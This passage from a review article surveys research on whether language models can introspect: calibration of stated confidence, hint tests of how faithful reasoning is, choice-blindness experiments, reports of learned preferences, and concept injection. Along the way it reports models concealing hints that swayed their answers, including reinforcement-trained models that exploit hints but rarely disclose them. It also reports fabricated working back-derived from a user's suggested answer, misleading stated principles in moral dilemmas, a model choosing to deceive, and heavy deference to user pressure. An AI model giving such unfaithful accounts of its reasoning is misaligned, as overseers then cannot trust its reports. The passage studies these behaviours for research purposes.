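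These components responded very little to whether an answer was true. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model had answered "architect". The researchers replaced such answers in four ways and averaged the effect over many questions. Before any replacement, the gap favouring high numbers averaged about 10.

| Example of the replacement | Kind of replacement | Average change in the gap |
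|---|---|---|
| politician | correct answer | −8.50 |
| political leader | correct answer in other words | −8.24 |
| priest | plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| board game | unrelated phrase | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount whatever the replacement was. The components seem to rate the model's own answer high and any other answer low. They share only three of their top ten with the components that retrieve the fact. But the researchers had selected cases in which the correct answer lowered confidence. In other cases it raised confidence, and a search of those cases found ten quite different components. Other parts of the network may therefore be somewhat sensitive to whether an answer is true.

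Subtracting an average "overconfidence" direction from each of the ten components, at the same strength for every question, reduced overconfidence. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. ECE fell less on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 0.281 to 0.188 in Qwen.

These gains do not necessarily mean that the models got better at spotting their errors. Platt scaling, a standard correction that just passes every stated number through one fitted curve, lowered Llama's ECE on PopQA to 0.008. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. A slightly stronger intervention in Llama lowered the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161,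 which suggests that Llama's stated confidence now separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

### Confidence as a sign of commitment

The replacement experiment fits well with Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. But the same gap would appear even if confidence were only a noisy estimate of being right. For example, if a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 60%, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, however poorly it predicts correctness.

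Kumaran tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using four models that answer without first reasoning. He took the probability a model gave its chosen option as the best available measure of its evidence, and removed from its stated confidence everything this probability could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain, with a median AUC of 0.64, but was no better than chance at predicting correctness (0.49). If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should have predicted neither. When he did the reverse, removing stated confidence from the option probabilities, the remainder predicted both correctness (0.69) and the later choice (0.63).

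So stated confidence contains information related to whether the model commits to an answer but not to whether the answer is right. This argument assumes that option probabilities capture most of the model's evidence, which is reasonable for these four models. The argument is weaker for models that reason before answering. In those models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than option probabilities did in four of seven comparisons, although it still predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of 16.

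The activations of Gemma 4 31B just after an answer show the same separation. The direction that predicted commitment was nearly orthogonal to the one that predicted correctness (cosine −0.01). Along the commitment direction, the answers formed two clusters. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the answers, and the model later abstained on 15.3%. This part of the model's state looks more like a decision than a probability, even before the model has seen an option to abstain.

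How separate the signals are depends on the model. In Gemma 4, the direction for stated confidence and the direction for option probabilities had a cosine of 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers. In the older Gemma 3 27B, the cosine reached about 0.80, so the two directions were very similar. Miao and Ungar compared stated confidence with actual accuracy rather than option probabilities, but the Gemma results are still a reason not to assume that the orthogonality in Qwen holds for language models in general.

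### A forecaster with the wrong scale

The stated number sometimes contains information about correctness. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to predict events from news articles. The model ends each forecast with a probability that its answer is right. Across 3,020 forecasts, this probability and a probe on the model's activations both had an AUC of about 0.76, but the probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. Stated confidence was nearly accurate below 50% but too high above it. Answers given with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given with 75% confidence were right only 44% of the time.

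The model's high confidence numbers are too high, and a curve that lowered them would correct much of the error. The model's stated confidence separates good forecasts from bad ones as well as the probe does, since their AUCs are equal. This doesn't prove that the two rest on the same signal, because two measures can be equally good overall and fail on different questions.

Two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, did worse at this. In GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUC of 0.78 and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.69 and 0.26 for the stated number. In GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe had an AUC of 0.77 and an ECE of 0.05, compared with 0.67 and 0.29. Sarfati and colleagues then excluded forecasts in which the reasoning had already revealed the answer or its probability. The probe's advantage in AUC remained clear in GLM-4.5-Air, but in GLM-4.7-Flash it could have been due to chance.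 Training in forecasting may have helped Eternis-Forecaster express more of its internal information in its stated number, although the models differ in other ways too.

Much of the information about whether a forecast is right could come from the prompt. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86 to 94% of the time when the news articles contained the correct answer, and 26 to 33% of the time when they did not. A model or a probe could separate good forecasts from bad ones fairly well by detecting whether the articles offered an obvious candidate answer. The model's reasoning had little effect on its confidence. When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of the forecaster skip its reasoning, it gave almost the same confidence on each question, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

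### Hedging words, abstention and numeric scores

A model can express doubt by hedging ("it might be"), declining to answer, or giving a low number. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) asked in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* whether these depend on the same features in Qwen3-4B. They used short logical stories. For example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue box. The right answer is that it might be. If the story also rules out the red box, the right answer is that it is.

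Of the 450 stories, 300 left the answer open. On those, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it replied in words, 27% when it was instructed to say "I don't know" if the answer was unclear, and 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5. The scores were by far the worst way to tell whether the model had noticed that the answer was open, even though any score below 5 counted as uncertain.

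To find the features behind this, the researchers used transcoders. A transcoder replaces an MLP block and reproduces its output from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, which makes each one easier to interpret. They chose 20 features that were more active in open stories and pushed the model towards words such as "might" and "could". Switching these off in stories that the model had got right reduced correct hedging from 99% to zero, while switching off the 20 features most specific to certainty changed nothing. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that this model expresses certainty by default, and that a small set of features overrides the default when doubt is warranted. If the override is too weak, the model sounds sure even when it should hedge.

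They then tripled the activity of the same 20 features in stories where the model had wrongly sounded certain. This corrected 32 of 34 errors in hedging and 30 of 82 in abstention. They had chosen the features using hedging words alone, so the effect on abstention is good evidence that hedging and abstention share a signal. The features also helped in Italian and Chinese, so they do more than promote particular English words.

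For numeric scores, the same change corrected only 1 of 241 errors, which hardly supports Mazzaccara and colleagues' claim that the features generalise to numbers as well as to the other two forms of expression. They explain that the model already put 95% of its probability on a score of 5, which left little room for change. But the hedging errors started out almost as lopsided, with only 11% of the probability on words of doubt, and boosting the features raised that to 95%. Numeric scores in this model probably depend at least partly on something other than these features. The prompt also asked for a score without asking for an answer, so the model may have handled it as a different task.

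There is therefore some sharing among confidence reports, most clearly between hedging and abstention, but in this experiment they share a signal about the story. A model can have complete confidence that "it might be in the blue box" is the right reply, so it could have a good signal for uncertainty about the story without having one for doubt about its own answer.

### Whether the signal is about the model itself

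A model could give a fairly informative confidence rating just by judging how hard a question looks. If it does this, its confidence should predict other models' accuracy about as well as its own. Moran and Whiting tested this in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), using 20 models, from older ones such as Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model to predict whether it could answer particular questions, then checked whether it could.

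The study analysed the yes and no replies with a form of factor analysis. This method assumes that each model has a hidden, continuous estimate of how likely it is to succeed, and says yes when the estimate passes the model's own threshold. On factual questions, one common factor accounted for much of the variation, including about 55% of the variance in the hidden estimates for one set of general-knowledge questions. Models largely agreed about which questions were harder and differed mainly in their thresholds. The pattern was less clear in mathematics and coding, where the method's assumptions did not hold.

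Models that share a sense of which questions are difficult might still have some self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting tested this by comparing models in pairs, checking, for example, whether Claude does better than Gemini on questions that Claude says it can answer and Gemini says it cannot. They correlated the difference in confidence with the difference in success, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average correlation was 0.037 on general knowledge, and even that disappeared when they compared only models of similar overall accuracy.

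One set of mathematics problems seemed to be an exception, with an average of 0.072. The signal came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had been trained for reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, many reasoning models attempted it first and then reported how it went, so their answers came from doing the task rather than from knowing their abilities in advance.

The average confidence of all the models usually predicted a model's success better than its own confidence did, even when Moran and Whiting sampled the model's own confidence 20 times. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUC was 0.75 for the group and 0.62 for the model itself. Averaging cancels out the quirks of individual models, which gives the group an advantage unrelated to introspection, so the comparison of pairs is the better evidence. In both tests, the models also state their confidence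 before they answer, so the results cannot rule out self-knowledge in the evaluation that Gemma stores after answering.

How often current models guess shows why thresholds matter. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The firm takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share that it answered wrongly instead of declining. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, both 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79%, but is not among these three.

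A low rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows much about the subject or its own errors. Models differ widely in how sure they must be before they answer, as GPT-4o and Gemma did in the abstention study, and a model that readily declines to answer will rarely guess.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran a stricter test of privileged access on something that researchers can measure directly. A language model gives every sentence a probability. For a pair such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", its preference is

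Direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the two sentences. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other, which they call Meta. If a model can consult its own preferences, its Meta scores should match its own Direct scores better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

Researchers tested 21 open models ranging from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. The models judged grammar well above chance by both methods, so they understood the question. But the correlation between replies (Meta) and probabilities (Direct) never exceeded 0.25, even within the same model, and a model's replies matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model about as well as its own. The result was the same when the models chose the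 better next word in news articles, encyclopaedia entries and two kinds of nonsense text.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that other models might do better, and judging grammar is a different task from judging one's own answer. Still, the result resembles the finding in Gemma, where token probabilities explain little of the stated rating. In both cases, the model's answer to a direct question is partly separate from the probabilities it uses to generate text.

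Readiness to commit may be more specific to the model. Kumaran's probe predicted Gemma 4's later choice to commit or abstain. Its AUC was 0.68 at the end of the question, before the model had answered, and 0.94 just after the answer. Most of the signal therefore appears only once the model has an answer, and the question's surface features cannot explain it. The signal would count as privileged access only if it also predicted the choice better than a second model that had seen the same question and answer. Even a rating that passed this test could be a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

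## Where a model's stated reasons come from

A confidence rating of 90% reports a single quantity, but an explanation has to name causes. The evaluation that Gemma stores after its answer is not known to contain a record of those causes. A model asked for its reasons could draw on the same information that decided the answer, or it could work out what would plausibly lead to such an answer, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. To tell which, researchers need to find out what decided the answer without relying on the model's account.

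### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They replaced its MLP blocks with a substitute built from interpretable features, similar to the transcoders used on Qwen3-4B, and tracked which features activated which others to produce the output.

Researchers found that the model added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimated the sum by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other path computed only the last digit. In it, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activated a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

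The last-digit feature also works outside sums. It was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and predicted the year 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the feature was supplying the last digit.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. They also traced how the model computed the sum in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the conversational setting had not made it switch to carrying.

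The researchers attribute the mismatch to how models learn. Training shaped the adding circuits by rewarding correct predictions, while the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations. Neither process requires the explanation to match the circuits. The model's account is partly right, since it did combine the 6 and the 9, but almost any method of adding would include that step. Nothing in the traced paths corresponds to the carried 1. The researchers traced how the model produced 95, not how it produced the sentence about carrying, so the case for calling that sentence a reconstruction rests on the mismatch and on what we know about training.

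Other models also add in unfamiliar ways. According to *a geometric calculator*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, Llama 3.1 8B does several small additions in parallel, each giving only a remainder. For 6 + 8, it computes that the answer has a remainder of 0 when divided by 2 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 or 10, and it combines remainders like these into 14. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by manipulating the helices.

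A model's explanation that it carries digits when adding could still be accurate. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that probes could read carries from the activations of an earlier Llama model as it added. That model might be using the carries, but probes alone can't show whether it does.

The Anthropic researchers also examined reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. In one problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, but it can't compute that cosine. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the trace showed that it got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 0.64, it computed the root regardless of the answer the user suggested. So a model's written working can accurately describe its computation on some problems and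 be made up on others.

### Hint tests

Circuit tracing takes a lot of work and succeeds on only some prompts. Hint tests avoid the need for it by planting a cause. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say B. The researcher then repeats the question with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its mind. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the model's reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. The disclosure rate counts only the answers that changed:

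disclosure rate = changed answers that acknowledge the hint / all changed answers

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that a hint could sway a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. The hint was either a suggested answer or a pattern in the positions of earlier answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the method to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

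Young ran a larger version with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Five of the six kinds of hint added text to the question. These hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those that included them, and the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those 10,276 runs. The disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably disclose hints more often than smaller ones.

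DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge was more generous, and that the model may have changed since. The judge clearly matters, as Young's two ways of scoring the same cases show. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other first searched for telltale words, counted any match as disclosure, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

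| What the hint said | Disclosure, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

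The two methods differ most when the prompt includes a professor's opinion. Almost all of the reasoning mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that only about half of it relied on the professor's opinion. Many models probably mentioned the opinion and then gave other reasons for the answer. Such an account misrepresents the deciding factor even though it omits nothing that was in the prompt.

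Models also acknowledged some kinds of hints more often than others. They were most likely to acknowledge hints that involved gaming the grader or using a stolen answer key, and least likely to acknowledge hints about their own supposed earlier answer. Young cites a sharper contrast from Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In Young's data every hint had changed the answer, so the difference there can't be due to some hints having no effect. One explanation is that models mention what is remarkable, and a stolen answer key is more remarkable than an expert's opinion.

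Training can increase a factor's influence on a model's answers without making the model more likely to report that influence. Young recounts that Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, in a setting where models learned to exploit hints more often. The models disclosed using the hints less than 2% of the time.

A model's reasoning text also differs from its final reply. By a rough word count, the models Young tested mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select an answer, not to explain it, so a short reply that omits the hint isn't necessarily evidence of suppression.

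In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted into the models' reasoning text an instruction to leave out an expected name, such as Einstein's. The inserted text also gave either a mild reason (pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name) or an extreme one (hatred of humans). It influenced the models' answers, but the models did not acknowledge this.

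In all of these tests, the cause of the model's answer is somewhere in the text. A model that discloses a hint may have noticed it and inferred its influence, as any outside reader could. A model may also omit a hint even though it had all the information it needed to disclose it. The disclosure rate therefore measures how complete an explanation is, but it is weak evidence of whether the explanation came from the computation that used the hint.

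Other causes never appear in the text. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), a model from the Gemma family reasoned about whether to be honest when honesty had a downside, and Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict the decision from the reasoning alone. The reasoning often read as a balanced list of pros and cons that didn't show what decided the choice, so it could come as a surprise when Gemma then chose to deceive.

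### Choice blindness

Another way to test whether a model's stated reasons depend on its decision is to ask it to explain a decision it never made. Psychologists have done this with people by secretly swapping their choices. In a well-known experiment with faces, people noticed only 13% of the swaps and confidently explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. This is called choice blindness.

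Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested 15 language models using 200 pairs of replies to users. Each model picked the better reply in a pair and gave its reasons. Wu then told the model that it had preferred the other reply. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 picked reply B, giving as its reason that B steered the conversation towards practical steps, and described reply A as unhelpful and repetitive. After being told that it had preferred A, it described A as focused and clear and called B a confusing tangent.

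Such reversals were rare in most models. Nine of the 15 accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Wu reports that models accepted it more often when their original preference was weak. But he counted a preference as weak if it differed from the human raters' choice, which is a poor measure of the strength of a model's preference.

A model can catch a swap without any memory of deciding, because its first reply is still in the conversation. Wu therefore repeated the experiment with a first reply that gave only the letter of the chosen response. Four models became significantly more likely to accept the false statement. The largest increase was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every swap.

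Wu concludes that some models had only been matching the user's claim against their own written reasons. That may be so, but the letter alone was enough to contradict the user, so DeepSeek-R1 had the information it needed to reject the swap. The experiment doesn't show whether it failed to check or detected the error and accepted the swap anyway.

A further condition isolates deference, because it contains no false statement to notice. Wu told the models correctly which reply they had chosen, then said that the other was much better and asked them to reconsider. The 13 models with usable results gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. So models that reliably corrected a false claim about their choice usually abandoned that choice under mild pressure. Giving in isn't always a mistake, since the user's opinion is some evidence about which reply is better, and many of the pairs were close. But the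 result means that agreement with a user is weak evidence that a model has lost track of what it chose.

Wu also ran the swap on 50 people, who noticed only 9% of 200 swaps. They had a harder task than the models because they could no longer see which reply they had picked. In 21% of all swaps, the person's explanation drew on the reply Wu had substituted, but in 34.5% it drew on the reply the person had chosen, even though they hadn't reported a swap. The original decision still influenced many explanations after people had accepted a false account of it.

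When a model accepts a swap, it has to build its reasons from the replies in front of it, and those reasons can be as fluent as its original explanation. Models can therefore produce plausible reasons for a choice they didn't make. This doesn't show that they explain ordinary choices the same way, and researchers have found some evidence that they don't rely only on the replies in those cases.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

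*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose a model decides that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, receives that decision and a new patient who differs from the first in one or two respects, such as age. It predicts the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

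The researchers measure the benefit with the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. That is a gain of 9.55 percentage points out of a possible 27.5, so the NSG is about 35%, meaning the explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect prediction with explanations, and a negative NSG would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

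Dividing by the possible improvement matters when some models are easier to predict than others. Explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 and the much smaller Qwen 3 4B both raised prediction accuracy by about 7.4 percentage points. But Claude was already more predictable, leaving less room for improvement, so its NSG was 28% against Qwen's 24%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on topics such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations helped the predictors for every model. The NSG was 11% for the smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and between 24% and 37% for all but the three smallest. In an initial check, explanations given with higher stated confidence also tended to help more.

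Explanations can help a predictor even if they don't accurately describe how the model made its decision. Predictors tended to predict a new answer whenever the case changed. In cases where the answer stayed the same, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without an explanation and 18.2% of the time with one. Any sensible explanation, from any source, might have reduced this tendency.

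The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes worked slightly less well than the models' own explanations in every family, which suggests that the benefit did not come only from having a plausible explanation. The advantage of a model's own explanation ranged from 0.8 points of NSG for Gemma 3 to 4.4 points for GPT-5. It did not depend on extended reasoning, since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had an advantage with reasoning switched off.

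In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The models made different predictions about a similar employee with longer service and more education. All five predictors got the model's answer for this second employee right when they had its own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

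The models' own explanations had only a small advantage over substitutes. For GPT-5, the NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.5% with substitutes. For Gemma 3, it was 28.6% and 27.8%. Across the five families, substitutes provided 84% to 97% of the benefit. Most of what makes these explanations useful is therefore available from general knowledge of how such cases are decided. A model might still get that part from its own decision process, if that process resembles those of other models, but the experiment provides no evidence of this.

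Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage as evidence of privileged access. It's weaker evidence than a strict test would give, because the substitute explanations came from models that were explaining their own answers and had not seen how the other model decided other cases. An observer who had studied GPT-5.2's past decisions might have learned that it gives a lot of weight to length of service. The result does show that a model's explanations carry some information specific to that model.

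Some explanations were seriously misleading. In roughly 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was highest in the smallest models and mostly between 6% and 9% in the most capable ones. These figures include cases in which the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation too.

In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and said it followed a principle of not intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The men died both times, so it can't have been choosing by that principle. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

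Moral dilemmas produced the worst explanations overall, with an average NSG of 6%, against 43% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's NSG on the dilemmas was −30%, so predictors would have done better without its explanations. The datasets differ in too many ways to be sure why, but we would expect this contrast if models explain themselves largely from general knowledge. A model that uses the diabetes risk factors listed in textbooks will be right when it cites them as its reasons. But if a model has learned to favour one sex in moral dilemmas, it will be wrong about its reasons when it cites the impartial principles that ethics texts recommend.

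### Reports of learned preferences

General knowledge is no help if the preferences are arbitrary. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters with randomly generated tastes. For instance, Gregor Samsa chooses between washing machines based on five attributes, including noise and price, each with a weight between −100 and 100. The training data contained only pairs of options and the right choice for each pair, not the weights.

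The researchers then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how heavily it weighted each attribute. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between these reported weights and the weights they inferred from its choices. Partway through training, Qwen3-32B's inferred weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but its faithfulness was only about 0.25. Later in training, the first correlation rose to 0.92 and faithfulness rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose nearly as well but never learned to report accurately.

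Atkinson and colleagues compared the faithful and unfaithful versions of the 32B model to find what had changed. Training had altered only an adapter, a small set of weights added to every layer. When they removed the adapter one layer at a time, the faithful version lost its preferences five to six layers earlier than the unfaithful one. This suggests that the information about preferences had moved to earlier layers. They propose that the network already has machinery for putting things into words, which can use the preferences only if they are available early enough.

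Qwen3-14B can't faithfully report the preferences it learns when training changes all 40 of its layers. Its reports became much more accurate when training changed only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but they didn't improve when training changed only later layers. Training all 40 apparently stores the preferences in the wrong layers for the model to report them accurately.

Atkinson and colleagues then asked whether deciding and reporting use the same parts of the network. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character. One adapter in each pair was added to the earlier, unfaithful version of the model, and the other to the later, faithful version. All of them made good decisions. For each adapter, they gradually turned its effect up from zero and estimated how much each part contributed to the model's output, first for decisions and then for reports. They compared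 the two sets of scores by cosine similarity.

The average similarity was 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. Scores for reporting peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Scores for deciding also peaked at layer 38 in the faithful models, but at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. The unfaithful models therefore seem to have read out their preferences at a layer where the deciding information was not yet available.

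Such scores only approximate what each part does, so the researchers also intervened directly. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested how well these parts supported the other. A faithful adapter needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than an unfaithful one to recover the same share of its full effect. This is good evidence that accurate reports and decisions can share a cause and don't just happen to agree.

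One weakness of the comparison is that every faithful adapter used one version of the model and every unfaithful adapter used the other, so longer training could have raised the similarity for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. To check this, the researchers compared 100 characters within the earlier version alone. Characters with higher similarity had somewhat more faithful reports, but the correlation was only 0.20 and could have been close to zero. Within the main groups, the scores also varied too much to tell whether a particular model was reporting faithfully.

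Some models reported accurately despite a low similarity score. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right weights without drawing on its decisions. Before this training, most of the Qwen models already reported their preferences better than chance, probably because they used common sense both to choose and to describe their choices. Researchers can distinguish such reports from those that draw on the decision only by looking inside the network.

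### What the deciding computation can supply

These findings suggest that where an explanation comes from depends on what it is about. A model is most likely to use the information that determined its decisions when it reports which factors matter to it and how much. The weights it gives those factors are lasting features of the network that shape many decisions, so training can make them available for both deciding and reporting. In the preference experiment, the model used the same learned weights again in a new conversation, so it didn't have to remember making a choice.

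The steps of a computation, however, may leave no record that the model can use later. Claude 3.5 Haiku combined two paths to reach 95 within a few words, and nothing in the traced circuit produced a description of them. If a user asks for the steps, the model can draw on many textbook accounts, but possibly on nothing else. Reasoning written before the answer can describe the computation more accurately, because the model may use it to reach the answer, as it did for the square root. But the model can also write such reasoning to fit an answer it already has.

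Causes specific to one occasion are an intermediate case. Suppose a user's remark, "I think it's Canberra", decided the model's answer. The model can mention the remark because it is still in the conversation. But to know that the remark decided the answer, the model would need either some trace of its influence or the ability to judge how it would have answered without it. Hint tests give little evidence that models reliably have either.

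Explanations and confidence ratings therefore have different sources. Gemma's rating comes from an evaluation it makes after answering, whereas the preference reports draw on weights that exist before the question is asked. The two could still share the machinery that puts internal information into words. In the preference experiment, reporting peaked at the same layer in faithful and unfaithful models, as we would expect if that machinery stays in place and its accuracy depends on the information it receives. Atkinson and colleagues didn't test whether this machinery also produces confidence ratings.

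## How models detect changes to their own activations

To test a model's reports about its internal states, researchers need to change its activations without changing the text, so that the model can report the change correctly only by drawing on its own processing or by guessing. Concept injection does this, and because the experimenters know what they injected, they can check the model's reply. A hint test does not meet this requirement because it puts the cause in the text, where any reader can find it.

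### Injecting a concept and scoring the reply

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the test using Anthropic's Claude models. To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reply. Lindsey then subtracted the average of the same recording for other words, which leaves roughly what is specific to bread:

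v_bread = a_bread − a_other words

In the test itself, the prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and will do so on some trials. It ends by asking whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, the experimenter adds the vector at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the reply:

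h′ = h + αv

where h is the normal residual stream at a token position and α is the strength of the injection. The prompt has the same words with or without the injection.

A second language model judges the replies. Lindsey counts a reply as a success only if it is coherent, reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the thought before using the concept word. The order matters because the injection also pushes the model to talk about the concept. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and then changed its answer. It could have inferred the injection from the out-of-place word, as any reader could, without detecting a change in its activations.

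Scoring detection and identification separately lets researchers test whether they depend on the same parts of the network. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare how often the model reports a thought on trials with an injection (the detection rate) and on trials without one (the false alarm rate). To test identification alone, they write the start of the model's reply, including the "yes", and check whether the model completes the sentence with the right concept.

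Identifying an added concept is less demanding than detecting that something was added. Adding a bread vector to a model's activations makes the word "bread" more likely in almost any context, so the model can name the concept without recognising anything about its own state. The concept of bread doesn't favour "yes" over "no" when the model is asked whether it detects a change, so detection needs a further step.

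### What Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected

Lindsey tested nine Claude models on 50 words. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer. That layer was about two thirds of the way through the network. False alarms were rare, and the released models gave none in 100 trials without an injection.

Weak injections often went unnoticed, and strong ones overwhelmed the model. After a strong injection of "vegetables", the model replied that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In another trial, which used a vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector had therefore influenced the reply without leading to a correct report. Even the successful replies contained claims that Lindsey could not check and that may be embellishment, such as a description of the thought as "overly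 intense".

Lindsey tested whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes by injecting them during unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. To test whether the model claimed to detect a thought so that it could talk about the concept, Lindsey invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of trials. The explanation in the prompt mattered. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

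At a suitable strength, subtracting a concept vector worked about as well as adding one, but the words the model then named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no clear pattern. Random vectors needed more strength and led to a report in only 9 of 100 trials. A model can therefore sometimes detect a change that has no obvious meaning.

### Words put in the model's mouth

Lindsey also tested whether models can tell their own words from words written for them by someone else. The experimenter asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident.

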